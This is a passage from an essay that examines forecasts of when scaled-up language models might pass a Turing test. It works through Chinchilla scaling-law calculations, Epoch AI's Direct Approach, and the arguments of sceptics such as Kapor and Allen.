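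These hard cases have little effect on the average loss. In one of Gwern's examples, the model has to choose "he" or "she" for a woman named Janelle. Guessing at random adds one bit to the loss, but spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is only 0.014 bits per character. A model could therefore gain a good deal of common sense while its average loss barely changed.

Gwern thought the argument that a model must understand text to predict it perfectly was logically impeccable, but he had never found it convincing because it felt "too much like a magic trick". Training such a model might take more text than exists, or the model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. He had also expected the gains from scaling to shrink by the time models reached about 100 billion parameters. He changed his mind because the gains had not shrunk with GPT-3.

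He calculated that another thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss from 1.73 to 1.24, asked what new abilities this would bring, and answered "I don't know." He compared this drop of roughly 30 per cent with a 50 per cent drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he had mixed his units. His figure for GPT-2, 3.3, is in bits, while his figure for GPT-3 uses natural logarithms. In the same units, GPT-2's loss was 2.3, so the earlier drop was only about 25 per cent. The correction helps his case, because the next thousandfold increase would then improve the loss by about as much, in percentage terms, as the widely admired step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

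### Do larger models stop making silly mistakes?

In *My Bet* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander based his argument on a cycle he had watched several times. A company shows off a new model. A critic, usually Gary Marcus, finds simple questions that it answers absurdly and concludes that answering them correctly requires real intelligence. A year or two later, a bigger model answers them correctly, and the critic finds slightly harder ones.

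Alexander took nine prompts from Marcus that GPT-2 had failed and gave them to the newest version of GPT-3. It got five to seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and the newer version got four and a half right. In one of them, somebody adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. The original GPT-3 had continued the story with "You are now dead." In the newer version's story, the drinker takes a sip to find out whether the grape juice has spoiled the taste. Alexander also tried similar questions of his own, in case OpenAI had corrected the model's answers to the published ones.

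Alexander's test was small, and its design favoured his conclusion. He marked the answers himself, and he reran only prompts that an earlier model had failed, so the score could only go up. Some of the improvement may have been luck, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The newer version also differed from GPT-3 in more than size. Marcus referred to it as InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, so the second comparison is poor evidence about the effect of adding parameters.

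Alexander's argument also covers only published mistakes, whereas the judge in a Turing test can invent new questions. Marcus offered to bet that he could still find plenty of failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4, and Alexander declined because he agreed. A larger model could correct every mistake on the old lists and still make new ones that reveal it as a machine in a two-hour interview. To pass, it would have to make silly mistakes only rarely, and Alexander's reruns didn't measure how often the newer model made them.

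In a second post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared language models with the brain. He put the brain's size at 100 trillion parameters, which he called the "irresponsible answer" because nobody knows how to calculate it. By that rough estimate, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. He couldn't see how anyone could conclude from this that a brain-sized model would fail. Marcus thought more text helped a machine match patterns but didn't give it any model of the world.

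Alexander replied that enough pattern matching might simply turn into a model of the world. He asked a five-year-old the same questions, and she scored 73 per cent, compared with the machine's 63 per cent. He pointed out that she wasn't missing any part of her brain and would get better at such questions as she grew up. He added that evolution had enough time to enlarge the brain in the few million years since humans and chimpanzees separated, but probably not enough to produce a new kind of brain.

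Alexander was much less certain than this might suggest, and described himself as close to 50-50. He gave a 66 per cent chance that before 2030 some language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps by doing better than a ten-year-old. But he gave only a 40 per cent chance that general AI would arrive without another paradigm shift, so even he thought that something besides size would probably be necessary.

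### Reading human accuracy off a chart

Paul Barba, in *Are We a $1B Investment Away from General AI?*, extended the GPT-3 paper's plots of accuracy against parameters. The extended lines consistently reached human accuracy at 15 to 20 trillion parameters, about 100 times GPT-3's size. Estimates of GPT-3's training cost ranged from $4 million to $12 million. Assuming that cost would grow in proportion to size, Barba estimated that the larger model would cost between $300 million and $1.3 billion. He thought it plausible that a $1 billion investment could produce a machine able to pass the Turing test.

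Barba assumed that the trend lines would stay straight, that benchmark accuracy was a fair guide to how well a model converses, and that the price would not include more training text per model. He warned that a small error in the fit could change the answer tenfold, that the trend might not hold, and that there might not be enough training text.

*Predictions for GPT-N* (2020), a forum post, examined the same results one test at a time and was less optimistic. It covered 63 benchmarks, with eight model sizes for each, and its author judged most of the curves by eye. About half seemed to be levelling off. These included PIQA, which tests practical knowledge such as how to find something lost on a carpet, and HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible ending to a short scene. Trivia scores were still rising steadily, and arithmetic scores were accelerating. The method assumes that eight points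 are enough to show the shape of a curve, and the author warned against relying on it much beyond the sizes tested.

A reader objected that scores on some of the tests where progress was flattening were already close to human or perfect, and accuracy can't go above 100 per cent. This is a good objection, but it also counts against Barba's extrapolation. He read off his answer where a straight line reached human accuracy, which on many tests is close to 100 per cent. A straight line is least reliable there, because the real trend has to flatten before it reaches that limit.

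Lukas Finnveden made the most careful attempt, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). He realised that plotting accuracy against size would mislead, because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens. That was more text than the small models could use efficiently, which made them look good next to the largest. So he worked in two steps:

1. He plotted accuracy against loss, after rescaling the scores so that random guessing counted as 0 and the best achievable performance as 1.
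2. He used the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate how much size, data and compute a model would need to reach a lower loss.

The crucial assumption, as he acknowledged, is that loss is a good proxy for skill. Under that assumption, a small model trained on a lot of data and a large model trained on little data should do equally well on the benchmarks if they predict text equally well.

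Performance improved at similar rates on most kinds of task, except arithmetic, unscrambling words, and a set of questions that people had written to fool language models. Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least a thousandfold increase in compute, which would have cost about $1 billion in 2020. He thought an increase of 100,000 to a million times would more likely than not be enough, at a 2020 cost of between $100 billion and $1 trillion. He expected better software and cheaper chips to reduce that cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years.

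Finnveden also marked the brain on his chart, at 200 trillion connections. The scores approached their maximum near the model size that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI, had given as her median estimate for an AI able to transform society. This agreement only weakly supports either forecast, because her 80 per cent range ran from 300 billion parameters to a billion billion. Finnveden did not equate top scores with human intelligence, and his best guess was that a model achieving them would still be much worse than people at many important tasks.

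### Working out the thousandfold increase

Two years later a better formula made it possible to estimate what extra parameters would do by themselves. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the following scaling law to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because people can continue most sentences in more than one way. The second term is a penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is a penalty for having too little training text. Their sum is the reducible loss. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

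For GPT-3, N is 175 billion and D is 300 billion, so the formula gives:

- penalty for size: 406.4 / (1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.34 = 0.061
- penalty for data: 410.7 / (3 × 10¹¹)^0.28 = 0.251
- loss: 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.00

About four fifths of GPT-3's reducible loss therefore came from too little training text. Multiplying the parameters by 1,000 divides the loss due to limited model size by about 10 but does not change the loss due to limited data. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with constants that other researchers published in 2024.

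| Model | Training compute | Loss (2022 constants) | Loss (2024 constants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 times the parameters | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 1,000 times the data | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 times both | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.73 | 1.83 |

A thousandfold increase in parameters alone would improve next-token prediction very little. Under the 2022 scaling-law constants, even an infinitely large model trained on GPT-3's text would have a loss of 1.94. GPT-3 assigns the correct next token a geometric average probability of 13.5 per cent. A thousand times the parameters would raise this to 14.3 per cent, and a thousand times both parameters and data would raise it to 17.7 per cent. Even an ideal predictor would reach only 18.5 per cent.

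The formula also helps to explain why the charts of 2020 looked so promising. The penalty for size was about 0.72 for the smallest of the eight models and about 0.06 for GPT-3, which was 1,400 times larger. Any further growth could therefore lower the loss by at most 0.06. Barba and others were extending the curve after most of the possible improvement from size had already happened. By the same formula, Barba's model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters would also have had a loss of about 1.95 if trained on the same text.

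Barba's price was too low for the same reason. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters should train on 216 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 41,000 times GPT-3's training compute. At the prices Barba used, this training would have cost between $165 billion and $500 billion, for a model smaller than the one he had in mind. Finnveden came much closer because he assumed that data would have to grow with model size.

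### How far to trust the formula

The constants published in 2022 were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them badly. This was partly because of rounding, and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early after the original team averaged its errors instead of adding them. Margins of error as narrow as those published would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500.

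The revised constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. They hardly change the estimated benefit of adding parameters, but they lower the estimated benefit of adding data. They also raise the estimated floor, E, by 0.13, which is more than twice the reduction in loss expected from a thousandfold increase in parameters. Any forecast of when a model will come close to perfect prediction depends on that floor, and even this well-studied formula left considerable doubt about it. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later checked the same chart by another method. It supported the wider margins of error and the original finding that parameters and data should grow together.

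The thousandfold calculation extrapolates far beyond the models used to fit the formula. A model with 175 trillion parameters would be about 11,000 times larger than the largest that Hoffmann and colleagues used. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula describes the original data well, but its predictions for larger models become less accurate the further their compute lies beyond that data.

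The estimate for parameters alone may also be too generous. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula failed for five models with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter. Some of these had losses up to 70 per cent higher than other models with similar compute, for unclear reasons. GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens per parameter, and a model a thousand times larger trained on the same text would have less than 0.002.

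The losses in the table can be compared only with each other. Hoffmann and colleagues used different text than OpenAI did and divided it into tokens differently, so their 2.00 for GPT-3 does not conflict with Gwern's 1.73.

### Why laboratories turned to data and reasoning

Kaplan and colleagues had advised laboratories to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. They attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier team's use of the same learning-rate schedule for every model, set for a long training run. A model partway through such a run performs worse than one whose schedule ends at that point. This made shorter training runs look less effective than they were and led the earlier team to underrate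 the value of more data.

To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test, and on most of the tests they shared it beat GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia. With the 2022 constants, Chinchilla's loss comes to 1.94, about as low as an infinitely large GPT-3 could go. With the revised constants it comes to 1.97, which is still an improvement over GPT-3 nearly two thirds as large as a thousandfold increase in parameters would bring. Chinchilla achieved this with 40 per cent of GPT-3's parameters, so parameter counts are a poor measure of how close a machine has come to a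 brain.

Gwern accepted the result at once. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he predicted that parameter counts would stop growing for standard models, which use every parameter on every token. Companies also had a commercial reason to keep models small. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but the company must then pay to run the model for every user. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that companies train small models, which are cheaper to run, on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

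Training text is harder to scale up than parameters. In 2020 Finnveden estimated that the largest public collection of web pages held a little over a trillion tokens. He could think of ways to get at least ten times as much from books, other web pages and private documents. A thousand times GPT-3's data would be 300 trillion tokens, about 300 times that collection.

Laboratories therefore looked for improvements that didn't depend on predicting more text, such as having models reason at greater length before answering. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes how large models do better on mathematical and commonsense problems when given worked examples that include the intermediate steps. Even adding "Let's think step by step" to a question can help. Laboratories later used reinforcement learning to train models to reason this way. The model attempts many problems, and the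 training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early example.

In 2020 Gwern imagined a similar system, built around a large predictive model and trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks, and in 2025 he added a note that this was roughly what had happened. But Hoffmann's formula has no term for reinforcement learning or for the time a model spends thinking, so a forecaster who extends the loss curve will miss whatever these methods add.

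### A lower loss is not common sense

Even if the formula were exact, it would predict the wrong thing for a Turing test. It predicts average loss, and most of the tokens in that average have little to do with common sense. Two models can have the same loss even if one is better at names and dates and the other at following what people want.

A model that predicts text better can improve on some tests and not on others. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 collections on which Hoffmann and colleagues compared them. Its accuracy on a large set of exam questions was 7.6 percentage points higher. But on PIQA, the test of practical knowledge, both models scored 81.8 per cent, although other systems had reached 90 per cent.

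The same uncertainty makes it hard to dismiss a small gain. A thousandfold increase in parameters would lower GPT-3's loss by about 0.055, which is roughly 0.02 bits per character if a token has about four characters. That is slightly more than the loss from guessing Janelle's pronoun. If Gwern is right that the last bits are deepest, a gain of this size could include a great deal of common sense. It could also consist almost entirely of slightly better guesses about rare names. A forecaster can't tell from the loss which to expect, because it is the same in both cases.

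An argument from scaling to the Turing test therefore needs another premise that connects the loss to what a judge would notice. Finnveden assumed that benchmark scores follow the loss, but a judge can ask about things that no benchmark covers. Other forecasters have tried to avoid the problem of common sense by using the loss to estimate how much text a judge would need to read to tell a machine's writing from a person's.

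## Estimating indistinguishable text from scaling laws

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, used a model's loss to estimate how much text a judge would have to read to tell the model's writing from a person's. The two researchers, then at Epoch AI, called their method the Direct Approach. They combined it with the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues to estimate how much training compute a model would need to go undetected over a given length of text. They wanted to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but the task they modeled is a kind of Turing test.

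### How loss becomes evidence

An ideal judge would read a text one token at a time, knowing exactly how likely a person and the model each are to write any given token next. If a person would choose the next token 2 per cent of the time and the model 1 per cent, the judge doubles the odds that a person wrote the text. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the token adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the evidence for a person. Some tokens favour the wrong author, so the total goes up and down, but on average it moves towards the correct answer.

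The average evidence per token is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(x) is the probability that a person writes token x next, and q(x) is the probability that the model gives it, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × ln[p(x) / q(x)]

It is zero when the model's probabilities match the human ones exactly. A model's loss on human text equals the unpredictability of the text itself plus this divergence. So if the floor E in the scaling law really is the unpredictability of human text, the reducible loss is the average evidence per token. A judge who starts at even odds then needs about this many tokens:

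tokens = ln(odds required) / reducible loss

To be 95 per cent sure, the judge needs odds of 19 to 1, or ln 19 ≈ 2.94 units of evidence. The 2022 constants give GPT-3 a reducible loss of 0.31, so the judge needs about 9 tokens, or seven words. The table shows the same calculation for the enlarged versions of GPT-3 from the previous section.

| Model | Tokens needed (2022 constants) | Tokens needed (2024 constants) |
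|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 9 | 15 |
| 1,000 times the parameters | 11 | 21 |
| 1,000 times the data | 30 | 42 |
| 1,000 times both | 70 | 185 |

In the last row, the reducible loss is 0.042 under the 2022 constants. All these figures are about a tenth too high because they ignore the 5 per cent of cases in which the judge stops at the wrong verdict. If the number of parameters alone increased a thousandfold, an ideal judge would need only a few more words to identify the machine.

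Longer texts quickly become expensive. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, worked out that when developers divide compute optimally between parameters and data, the 2022 constants give

reducible loss = 1070 / C^0.154

where C is the training compute in FLOP. Doubling the length of text takes about 90 times the compute, and a tenfold increase takes about three million times.

### Allowing for human judges

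Because no human judge knows the exact probability of every word, Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence by a "slowdown" factor. With a slowdown of 10, a judge needs ten times as many tokens as the ideal judge. The authors also show that a judge who uses the evidence correctly but notices only a tenth of it gathers evidence at the same average rate as this slowed judge.

They had no measurement of the slowdown, so they proposed an experiment. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90 per cent sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would earn rewards for speed and for judging their own confidence accurately. Researchers could then compare how much the volunteers read with how much an ideal judge would need. In the meantime, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which uses the method to forecast dates, relied on a poll of Epoch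 staff. The poll gave a median slowdown of 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th of 290.

Liu roughly estimated the slowdown from *Human or Not?*, an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. Players guessed correctly in 60 to 70 per cent of games, after each side had written perhaps 30 to 50 tokens. Liu inferred that they gathered between 0.01 and 0.03 units of evidence per token. The scaling law gives 0.14 for GPT-4, using an outside estimate of its training compute, so the slowdown would be between 5 and 14. Liu had no usable figures for several other models that were also in the game.

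These results suggest that "slowdown" is the wrong description. At 0.14 units per token, 40 tokens contain 5.6 units of evidence. If the evidence is normally distributed across chats, a judge who saw all of it but gave it too little weight would still lean towards the right answer about 95 per cent of the time. A judge who noticed only a tenth of it would be right about 70 per cent of the time, which is much closer to the observed result. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, had already objected that people who knew they were slow could correct for it. He thought it more likely that judges sometimes mistake evidence for one side as evidence for the other.

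The slowdown matters a great deal, as a calculation for the Kurzweil–Kapor bet shows. Suppose a candidate writes 3,000 tokens, or about 2,250 words, in a two-hour interview, and the judge wants to be 95 per cent sure. The machine would need this much training compute to last the full two hours:

| Slowdown | Compute (2022 constants) | Compute (2024 constants) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 × 10³² FLOP | 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
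| 53 | 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 290 | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 2 × 10²² FLOP |

In the bottom row, a well-proportioned model with less compute than GPT-3 could pass, which is hard to believe given GPT-3's silly mistakes. In the top row, a machine would need between 200,000 and 35 million times the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Liu gives for GPT-4. The method isn't much use for predicting when a machine will win the bet until somebody measures how good the judges are.

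### From compute to a date

Epoch AI chose a harder task than conversation. It reasoned that a model able to write scientific papers indistinguishable from real ones would probably be transformative. An average paper has about 5,600 tokens, but the staff disagreed about how long a text the model would need to produce, with an 80 per cent range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

To narrow the range, Barnett suggested in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* asking how long a text an existing model, Chinchilla, could write coherently about 90 per cent of the time. Someone who thinks it could write a tweet but not a short blog post should put the slowdown between 10 and 50. He extrapolated from there to the length of a scientific paper and concluded that 10⁴⁰ FLOP was a reasonable upper limit. His central estimate was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

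Epoch AI estimated a date by comparing the compute requirement with projections of better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending. An early version had implied a chance of about 12 per cent that transformative AI already existed, so Epoch AI reduced the probability of requirements close to the amount of compute companies had already used. It also moved the estimates closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time, because the method gives an upper bound. For instance, a requirement of 10³² FLOP became 10³⁰.

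The resulting forecast gives a 57 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85 per cent by 2050. The median is 2029, the same year as Kurzweil's prediction but for a different event. The 10th percentile is 2025 and the 90th is 2084. Epoch AI cautioned that these numbers illustrate what the trends imply and are not its authors' overall view.

The median was 2036 in the version that Hadshar examined with the Forecasting Research Institute in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, and 2033 in the version that Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* described in May 2024. Epoch AI had raised its assumptions about spending and algorithmic progress in October 2023.

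Hadshar replaced some of Epoch AI's inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament but kept its estimate of how much compute human-like text requires. The median date moved from 2036 to 2052 with the experts' forecasts, and to 2065 with those of the superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The largest cause was the expected growth in spending on the biggest training runs, which Epoch AI put at 34 to 91 per cent a year and the superforecasters at 6 to 11 per cent. Total spending on AI computing has since grown much faster than the superforecasters' range, which favours Epoch AI on this point.

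Liu drew a different conclusion from almost the same estimate of compute. With a slowdown of 10, a model that could write a convincing 4,000-word paper would need two billion times GPT-4's compute, or about 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is within Barnett's central range. At GPT-4's assumed cost of $10 million, that much compute would cost 200 years of the world's economic output, and Liu considered it virtually certain that the first human-level AI would not be just a larger GPT. Epoch AI expected better algorithms and chips to lower the cost steeply, so its forecast depends on those improvements continuing for many orders of magnitude.

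### The uncertain floor

Sempere called E a "dangling parameter" because researchers can estimate it only by fitting the other constants too. A reader of Barnett's post made the stronger objection that E is only the lowest loss that one kind of model can reach with one kind of training, and need not equal the unpredictability of the text. Barnett replied that the two should coincide if the models are flexible enough. He accepted that they probably would not coincide for real models, partly because these can see only a limited amount of the preceding text.

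This could limit the method. Suppose the true unpredictability is 1.69, the floor in the 2022 fit, but the models can't get below 1.82, the floor in the 2024 fit. The difference of 0.13 would remain no matter how much compute a company used, and an ideal judge would never need more than about 23 tokens to tell the model's text from human text.

Small errors in the estimated floor also matter when a model's loss is close to it. If the measured loss is 0.042 above the estimated floor, an ideal judge would need 70 tokens to tell the model's text from human text. If the true floor is just 0.02 higher, the judge would need about 133.

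Liu compared the 2022 floor with other estimates of how unpredictable English is, which came from people guessing the next letter and from programs compressing Wikipedia. Most were around 0.8 bits per character, while the scaling law gives 0.54. This gap is weaker evidence against the floor than it seems, because most of the other estimates are upper bounds and the texts differ. By Liu's conversion, 0.8 bits per character would be a loss of about 2.5 per token. That is higher than the loss the formula gives GPT-3, so it can't be the floor for the text Hoffmann and colleagues used. Still, the gap shows how hard it would be to check the floor independently.

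Convergence Analysis noted that the 2024 correction to the scaling law brings Epoch AI's dates forward. This is because the corrected constants reduce the compute needed. In the calculation for the bet, they reduce it by a factor of about 40 for a two-hour interview at the median slowdown.

### Rare mistakes and awkward questions

Loss measures how well a model predicts human text, but the judge also reads text the machine wrote. The evidence in that text depends on the reverse divergence, D(q‖p), which the loss doesn't measure. Liu assumed that the forward divergence, D(p‖q), and the reverse divergence are about equal when the model is close to human. They can differ greatly if the model occasionally writes something no person would.

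Suppose a model imitates people perfectly except that one token in a hundred is something no human writes. Its reducible loss is 0.01, so an ideal judge reading a person's text would need about 290 tokens to be 95 per cent sure that it was human. Reading the machine's text, the judge would see the first impossible token after about 100 tokens on average, and would then be certain that a machine wrote it. Sempere raised this problem too, comparing it to the badly drawn hands that made the output of some image generators recognisable.

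Liu acknowledges that the judge in the calculation only reads. Judges in a real Turing test also ask questions, and a good judge steers the conversation to where the machine is weakest. Suppose all of the reducible loss of 0.042 comes from one token in fifty, each worth 2.1 units of evidence. A reader would still need about 70 tokens to be 95 per cent sure, but a judge who knew how to prompt the informative ones could be that sure after two of them.

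Barnett and Besiroglu assume that the statistics of language stay the same throughout a text and that any long sample represents the whole. They acknowledge that this isn't strictly true, since the probability of a word can depend on something written much earlier. This is a problem for a two-hour interview, where the best evidence of a machine may be a contradiction between the first ten minutes and the last. Another reader of Barnett's post thought the assumption probably made the forecast too early.

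*Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) explains that a scaling law applies only to the kind of data used to train the models. Hoffmann and colleagues used mostly web pages and books, so a model close to the floor on their text could be further from it when answering a stranger's questions. Barnett agreed that better data might change the results, and said he had none for scientific writing.

The calculation fits chat models even less well. Companies train them further to be helpful and polite, which deliberately moves their writing away from average human text. A chat model can therefore be easier to recognise than the raw predictor it came from. A persona prompt may make its writing more like an ordinary person's again, but the loss from the original training doesn't measure either change.

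### What the authors made of it later

Barnett wrote that the method might be useless for forecasting transformative AI and called this "the most likely outcome". He still thought it better than Cotra's forecast, which relied on comparisons with the brain and spread its estimate over more than 20 orders of magnitude. He also conceded that forecasters might need results on actual tasks instead of loss.

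Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), at Apple, fitted a power law that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute, for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. It extrapolated better than the older method of predicting the loss and then using it to predict accuracy, which compounds errors. Forecasters who use the power law don't have to interpret the loss, but they still have to know what accuracy would convince a Turing test judge.

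Barnett and Besiroglu wrote the Direct Approach together but later disagreed about the date, so their shared formula did not settle the question. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett expects AI to transform the economy within 10 to 15 years. The listing for the 2025 podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* gives Besiroglu's forecast as 2045 or later.

### Does a machine need to write like everyone?

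Barnett and Besiroglu's main assumption is that a machine nobody can tell from an expert must be at least as competent as the expert. They give the example of a chess program that a grandmaster can't distinguish from another grandmaster in fewer than 250 moves. Most games end well before that, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster. They accept, as Turing did, that a machine can be competent without seeming human, so their compute figure is an upper bound. Barnett admitted that the true requirement might be so far below it that the bound is of little use.

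The bound can be loose even for a Turing test, where indistinguishability is the goal, because the method requires a model to reproduce the whole range of human writing, while a candidate in the test only has to resemble one person. A model that always wrote as the same convincing retired teacher would predict other people's text very badly, so its loss would be high. According to the formula, an ideal judge would identify it within a few words, although a human judge might talk to it for two hours without suspecting anything.

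Other readers questioned whether imitating text is enough for competence. One pointed out that important new papers go beyond everything written before, so a model that matched the existing literature might only rehash it. Barnett replied that even the models of the time could write original poems, which suggested that they were learning to produce such work, not just copy it. Another reader argued that science requires observing the world, and that existing text may leave out patterns a machine would need to reason as people do. Barnett agreed that good reasoning might not be enough to transform science, and said he had no scaling data from anything better than internet text.

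## The sceptical case: why growth might not bring common sense

Doubts that text contains everything a machine would need are older than language models, and Mitchell Kapor based his side of the 2002 bet on them. Later sceptics have argued that a machine trained on text has no model of the world, that further training only makes it more reliable at things it could already do, and that nobody understands the mind well enough to build one by a predicted date.

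Sceptics differ in how much they claim. A few doubt that any machine will ever converse as well as a person. Others accept that one might, but think enlarging today's systems won't be enough. The most cautious say only that nobody can predict when it will happen. An argument that supports one of these positions may not support the others.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, pointed out that people have bodies, senses and feelings, which shape what they remember and who they take themselves to be. He thought most of the knowledge people gain this way was tacit, meaning that they use it without being able to say all that they know or how they know it. Books would therefore leave it out, and a machine that learned by reading would lack it. Kapor could imagine a computer getting a perfect SAT score or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, since both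 rely on recalling facts. But he thought a judge could spot a machine that had merely scanned a library, because of what it "does not know and cannot know", as easily as she could spot a savant, a person with one extraordinary gift and severe limits elsewhere.

However, a text-only test also limits the judge. If nobody can put an experience into words, the human foils can't describe it, and the judge has nothing to compare the machine's answer with. If people can describe it, some of them probably have, and the machine can read what they wrote. Novelists write convincingly about wars they never fought in. Kapor concluded too quickly that a machine can't talk about an experience it hasn't had.

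His argument is stronger for facts that are easy to write down but nobody has had a reason to. A judge might ask whether you can see your own elbow while your hand is on the back of your neck. A person can try it and answer within seconds, but a machine that has only read must work it out from descriptions of other things, and the judge can keep inventing such questions.

Kurzweil replied that machines would have real or virtual bodies and would also learn directly from people. Kapor had also suggested that hormones, which regulate emotion, might make the brain a poor fit for the computer metaphor. Kurzweil answered that the hormonal system is far simpler than the neurons and carries much less information. He distinguished consciousness itself from the behaviour people associate with it, such as self-reflection, and pointed out that a Turing test measures only behaviour. That answer is sufficient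 for the bet. His reply about bodies turned out to matter less, because the first fluent language models had no bodies and learned by reading, so they were a test of Kapor's argument in nearly its original form.

The history of AI also supported Kapor's scepticism. In the 1950s, programs played checkers and proved geometry theorems, which raised hopes that later work disappointed. In the 1980s, investors backed companies selling expert systems, which applied stored human knowledge to narrow fields, and many of those companies failed. Kurzweil agreed that expert systems were limited, but said that much criticism of AI was criticism of that method, whereas human intelligence depends on recognising patterns. The old failures are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of dates, but they are much weaker evidence about a method that nobody had yet tried on a large scale.

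### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity" around 2045, when machine intelligence would far exceed our own. The forecast relies on the same assumption about software as his date for the Turing test. In the extracts reprinted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), Allen and Greaves object that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law, and that such laws "will work until they don't". They argue that faster computers would only run today's software faster, and that smarter software would require a scientific understanding of human cognition, which they thought researchers had barely begun to acquire.

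Allen and Greaves also expected that understanding to become harder to gain. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their main passage, in which they argue that scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they look more deeply into a natural system. A computer contains billions of identical transistors, but Allen and Greaves thought evolution and the environment had refined every circuit in the brain individually, so each closer look would reveal more variation. They thought even a complete map of the brain would not be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* gives their comparison with a diagram of a bird's anatomy, which doesn't show an engineer how the parts work together in flight.

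In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book. In the passages that *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* reprints, he compared his law to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. He thought that individual inventions were likewise unpredictable, but that the overall price of computing was highly predictable. He also repeated that when one technology reaches its limits, researchers find another.

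Kurzweil answered the claim that evolution and the environment had refined every circuit individually by pointing to the small size of the genome. He estimated that the cortex contains about a billion repeated pattern recognisers.

The comparison with gases is weak. A gas is predictable because it contains an enormous number of molecules that behave alike, but a few large companies make most advanced chips, and they reach the same physical limits at about the same time. More importantly, the comparison concerns hardware, and Allen and Greaves had objected to the forecast for software. According to AI Impacts, the real disagreement is about how quickly people gain the understanding needed to write the software.

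Neither side measured the speed of progress. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* judged that Allen's essay did not contain enough support to settle the question. Even if progress is slow and much work remains, we can't tell whether researchers will finish by 2045 without some measure of both the speed and the remaining work.

AI Impacts' reconstruction lists three ways of getting the software: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves gave detailed reasons against the first two, but their argument was weakest against the third. There they argued mainly that AI research seemed far from success and was not improving exponentially. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied within days that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. He was thinking of brain scanning,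 but the same holds for language models, because engineers wrote only the training procedure, which then produced the settings that made the model fluent.

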